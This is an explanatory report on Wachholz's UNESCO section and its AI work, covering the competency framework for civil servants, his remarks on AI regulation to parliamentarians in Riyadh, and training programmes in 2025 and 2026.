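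The IGF therefore used two names for the section at the same event. The moderator's version is probably newer, because the speaker page reprints the standard biography, which may have been out of date. The moderator's version also resembles the name of the section's parent division. ICEGOV's *Marielza Oliveira*, an undated page from a conference on electronic government, calls it the Division for Digital Inclusion, Policies and Transformation and lists Oliveira as its director. The dates of the changes are unknown.

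The section's duties seem to have changed less than its name. In 2019 Bussemaker described UNESCO's AI work as covering ethics, the use of AI for the UN's development goals, training, policy advice and discussion among governments, companies and civil society. The 2024 speaker page lists nearly the same work, adding human rights and "related risks". The main difference is that AI was an extra in 2019, whereas it is the only part of the section's work that the later biography mentions. Both texts describe what UNESCO as a whole does on AI, so they are weak evidence of what this section did. It is also unclear what happened to the section's older work on technology in schools, for which the Education Sector had its own unit.

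### Wachholz, Sibal and the Recommendation on AI ethics

Prateek Sibal, a programme specialist in Wachholz's section, appears to run most of its AI work day to day. IGF's *Prateek Sibal* describes him as leading the whole sector's work on AI and digital transformation, with a focus on training for governments, parliaments and courts. According to RegHorizon's *Prateek Sibal*, these training programmes have supported over 100 countries, and Sibal represents UNESCO at GlobalPolicy.AI, where eight intergovernmental organisations exchange ideas on AI policy. ICEGOV's *Prateek Sibal*, which uses the section's older name, says he "coordinates" the AI work rather than "leads" it.

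These descriptions probably come from Sibal, but they don't conflict with Wachholz's biography. A chief can be responsible for a section's plans, staff and results while a specialist designs the programmes and deals with the countries.

Wachholz has publicly promoted UNESCO's best-known text on AI, the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which the member states adopted in 2021, but there is no evidence that he or his section wrote it. The Social and Human Sciences Sector probably led the drafting, because the published text's document code begins with that sector's abbreviation, SHS. *ユネスコ事務局（本部）の組織* (2026), a chart of UNESCO's headquarters from Japan's education ministry (MEXT), shows SHS as separate from Wachholz's sector, CI.

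### The competency framework for civil servants

In 2022 a working group of the Broadband Commission published a framework of the AI and digital skills that civil servants need. Audrey Azoulay, then UNESCO's Director-General, and Pekka Lundmark, then chief executive of Nokia, chaired the group. Tawfik Jelassi, then UNESCO's Assistant Director-General for Communication and Information, presented the framework in New York that September, according to the Open Knowledge Foundation, which campaigns for open data.

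The case for the framework rested partly on a UNESCO survey of 32 African countries. The working group reported in the Broadband Commission's *What competencies do public sector officials need to enhance national digital transformations?* that 78% of these countries asked for help with training government officials and 80% wanted advice on AI policy. Governments rarely turn down offers of help, so these figures may overstate how much they would use it. The finding that 47% of 198 countries had no strategy for improving digital skills in the public sector is harder to dismiss.

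The framework has three domains and 14 competencies. The examples in the table come from a policy brief on the framework, UNESCO's *AI and Digital Transformation Competencies for Civil Servants*.

| Domain | Competencies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Digital planning and design | Systems thinking; identifying and solving problems; strategic foresight; agile strategy | An official who works on education policy draws up several "what if" scenarios for the coming decades |
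| Data use and governance | Digital literacy; decisions based on data; open data and open government; privacy and security; legal, regulatory and ethical frameworks; AI fundamentals | Experts assess how an AI system affects privacy and ethics before, during and after its development |
| Digital management and execution | Focus on people; iteration; agile execution; digital leadership | The head of a digital service sets the team's goals and works out what skills an AI project needs |

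The full report, the Broadband Commission's *Artificial Intelligence and Digital Transformation Competencies for Civil Servants*, adds five attitudes: trust, creativity, adaptability, curiosity and experimentation. Each domain also has basic, intermediate and advanced levels and a set of skills specific to AI. In planning, for example, officials at the basic level should understand that problems are complex and connected, while those at the intermediate level should take a long-term view and use simple tools to anticipate and solve problems. These levels appear in *Artificial Intelligence and Digital Transformation Competency Framework for Civil Servants*, a set of slides from the UN's public administration network (UNPAN).

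The data domain is the most useful of the three because it covers things that an official can learn and a manager can check, such as whether a new system complies with privacy law. Much of the planning and management material would suit almost any modern office, and curiosity seems hard for a ministry to test in its staff.

Five of the framework's nine recommendations are for everyone:

- make people aware of the skills
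- adapt them to local conditions
- share learning materials
- monitor the effects of AI projects
- exchange knowledge between countries

Two more recommendations are that governments start with a national strategy and make training part of it. The last two are that universities build courses around the framework and that companies help with training. The head of Nokia was co-chair and so had some stake in the advice about companies.

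It is less clear whether the framework improves public services. According to UNESCO's brief, going paperless cut processing time in Panama's justice system by 96%. That shows how much a government can gain from digital technology, but not that teaching officials these 14 competencies would produce similar gains elsewhere.

Wachholz took part in the working group but isn't one of the policy brief's four credited authors: Tommaso Balbo Di Vinadio, Colin van Noordt, Carlos Vargas Alvarez del Castillo and Renata Avila. The Broadband Commission lists him among nine UNESCO participants, alongside Oliveira and Sibal, but doesn't describe what any of them did. Sibal was the contact for the brief and UNESCO's speaker at a session on the draft in April 2022, according to ITU's *Civil Servant 2.0* (2022). Wachholz may have supervised the work or helped to plan it, as a section chief normally would,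 but no document confirms this.

### What Wachholz told parliamentarians in Riyadh

The Riyadh session is the fullest public record of Wachholz's views on AI. He spoke on a panel about training for parliaments, with speakers from Google, the German development agency GIZ and ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names. The moderator, Rima Al-Yahya of Saudi Arabia's Shura Council, asked him which approaches to AI regulation he recommended, especially for parliaments with fewer capabilities.

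Wachholz replied that there was "no one‑size‑fits‑all approach" and that most countries would probably combine several. He said that more than 30 countries had adopted AI regulation over the past year and, citing Stanford's AI Index, that mentions of AI in legislative proceedings had doubled between 2022 and 2023. Thirty countries is a lot for one year, so he may have meant the total up to then.

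He then went through a UNESCO paper to which more than 100 parliamentarians had contributed, along with legal and AI experts. He said that it distinguished nine approaches, but the captions record only eight:

- **Principles:** broad ethical principles guide the development of AI, as in UNESCO's Recommendation.
- **Standards:** AI systems have to meet specific technical standards.
- **Experiments:** the rules stay flexible, and regulators try things out as the technology changes.
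- **Existing law:** parliament amends the laws it already has.
- **Transparency:** AI systems operate openly, and people can get information about them.
- **Risk:** the law requires people to assess and reduce the risks of AI applications, as in the European Union's AI Act.
- **Rights:** human rights come first wherever AI is used.
- **Liability:** the law assigns responsibility for problematic uses of AI and sets penalties.

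This overview is helpful but does not really answer the moderator's question. A parliament with few lawyers and no engineers needs to know which approach it can manage and where to begin. Wachholz came closer to an answer when Al-Yahya asked whether UNESCO adapted its advice to each country. He suggested assessing a country's situation before choosing tools, and said UNESCO had used its AI assessment in more than 60 countries. The policy-makers' toolkit he had managed in Bangkok took ministries through much the same steps.

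Wachholz also gave three reasons for regulating AI: to deal with a public problem, to protect people's rights, and to create conditions in which the technology can develop safely. He thought any one of them could justify a law, but that lawmakers should also check that they had suitable tools and that the law was legally, politically and administratively feasible. He recommended consulting widely and trying out rules in "sandboxes", where companies can test products under a regulator's supervision.

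#### Whether to regulate now

Several members of parliament doubted that they needed an AI law yet. Jamal Fakhro of Bahrain, identified in Digital Watch's *Building parliamentary capacity to effectively shape the digital realm* (2024), had heard company representatives argue that morning that no regulation was necessary at this stage, and he asked whether laws on privacy, data and consumer protection might be enough. Catherine Mumma, a Kenyan senator, thought it might be too early for an AI law and that a poorly informed one could stifle innovation. She suggested strengthening the laws against specific harms, such as child protection laws.

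Wachholz was "astonished" to hear that companies saw no need for regulation, because in his experience they wanted clarity. He gave the example of an unnamed European country that had invited companies to supply information systems for its schools. Some of the systems used AI and raised problems with privacy and with how the companies expected to earn back their investment. When the government then tried to regulate, the companies objected that it couldn't change the rules partway through.

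The story is better evidence for early rules than for his point about what companies want, because these companies complained when regulation arrived and might well have complained earlier too. Google's speaker, Olga Skorokhodova, partly agreed with him, saying that AI was too important not to regulate, but also too important to regulate badly. Becky Burr, an ICANN board member, said that a law written for a particular technology can be out of date as soon as it is signed, a problem his example doesn't address. Wachholz had acknowledged the problem of speed himself, saying that UNESCO's Recommendation took about three years, so regulation needed some flexibility.

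His answer to Mumma was closer to her position. He said existing laws, including human rights law, could already limit some of the harms, and that UNESCO was training judges to use them. The training makes sense because existing laws are of little use against new harms if judges don't understand the technology. But courts mostly act after someone has been hurt, and he did not say which harms would need new legislation.

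Apart from privacy in schools, Wachholz mostly spoke of AI risk in general terms, as something that countries should assess and laws should reduce.

#### Training for judges and parliaments

According to Wachholz, UNESCO had a network of 36,000 judges, prosecutors, lawyers and other people in the justice system, and about 8,500 of them had received training on AI and digital transformation, online or face to face. A workshop in Kenya two weeks earlier had brought together 35 judges, and four courses in Qatar had reached 60 or 70 people. These figures show that the programme was large, but they don't measure what the judges learned or whether their rulings changed.

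Parliaments had received less attention. Maha Abdel Nasser, an Egyptian member, said she knew of many programmes for governments but none for parliamentarians. Alhagie Mbow of the Gambia made a similar complaint and added that bills on technology can sit in parliament for a long time because few members understand them. Wachholz had already mentioned a few workshops that UNESCO had held with the Inter-Parliamentary Union and the IGF, but a few workshops reach only a small share of the world's lawmakers.

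He offered them an online course, planned for mid-2025, with six modules and about 12 hours of study. He admitted that it would not be very comprehensive. Mumma had asked for broader training, for members of every committee, because AI would also come up in laws on health, water and finance. A short online course could at least reach those members at little cost. It is unknown whether the course opened on time.

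When a member from Qatar asked for more cooperation with parliaments in the Gulf, Wachholz said that UNESCO could act as a "neutral broker" because its staff were civil servants with no vested interest. That is a fair contrast with Google, which also trains officials but sells AI products. However, UNESCO has its own interest in countries adopting its Recommendation and using the assessments and courses based on it.

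### The work in 2025 and 2026

At the end of the Riyadh session, Wachholz invited the members of parliament to a conference in Paris on AI and digital transformation in the public sector. UNESCO had apparently planned the conference for February 2025, the date given in *Leading in the Digital Era*, Digital Watch's machine-made report of an earlier talk by Jelassi, but it took place on 4–5 June instead. The German development ministry's data lab took part, according to BMZ Digital.Global's *Modernising Public Administration*.

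One aim of the conference was to build a network of the schools where countries train their civil servants, according to UNESCO's announcement. This is a sensible way to go beyond single workshops, because these schools teach new officials every year and can keep a course going after UNESCO leaves. The conference was also meant to contribute to the 20-year review of WSIS, Wachholz's former subject. On the second day, ITU and UNESCO held a joint session on AI skills. ITU's *AI Skills and Capacity Building to Strengthen All Stakeholders* (2025) lists UNESCO's speaker for the session only as "TBC". Apart from the invitation in Riyadh, nothing shows what Wachholz did for the conference.

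The two organisations also have a joint training programme for the public sector. In a speech about it, an ITU representative described "policy labs" in which participants write AI strategies for real cases from their own countries, in fields such as health, farming or social protection. ITU contributes its knowledge of networks and technical standards, and UNESCO contributes its work on ethics and human rights. The labs should help with a weakness of the competency framework, which lists skills but gives officials no practice in using them.

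The framework became the basis of a free online course by UNESCO and the University of Oxford. Grigoryan (2025), in *Launch of New UNESCO-Oxford MOOC on AI and Digital Transformation in Government*, announced that the course would open to civil servants worldwide on 10 November 2025, in English and Spanish. ReSPA, a regional school of public administration, says on its *Learning corner* page that participants learn to judge how ready their organisation is for digital technology, spot the human rights risks of AI and deal with its legal and security questions. A plan from September 2025 aimed to train 15,000 civil servants and 5,000 judicial personnel in Africa. The judicial training would be more than half as large as all the AI training for the justice system that Wachholz had reported in Riyadh.

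### Does Wachholz still hold the post?

The latest dated evidence that Wachholz headed the section is the Riyadh session of 17 December 2024. The biographies are undated, so they can't show whether he still headed it in late 2026.

Nearly all of his superiors have been replaced since then. Khaled El-Enany succeeded Azoulay as Director-General in November 2025, as Smedley (2025) reported for UNESCO's national commission in the United Kingdom. Mariya Gabriel, a former foreign minister of Bulgaria, joined UNESCO in 2026 as ADG for Communication and Information, according to Re-Imagine's *Who we are*, and MEXT's chart shows her in the post that April. EuroDIG, a European forum on internet governance, lists Guilherme Canela as Director for Digital Policy, Inclusion and Transformation, a title close to Oliveira's old one, in *WSIS+20 Review Outcomes and the Path to Implementation* (2026).

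None of this is strong evidence that Wachholz has left. A new Director-General often brings in new ADGs, but section chiefs are career staff and usually stay. Canela's title also suggests that the division still exists after the change of leadership, and the section may too. But Wachholz had been a section chief for more than five years by the time of the Riyadh session, and UNESCO moves staff between posts. He may well still be in the job, but only a staff list or a speaker's page from 2026 could confirm it.
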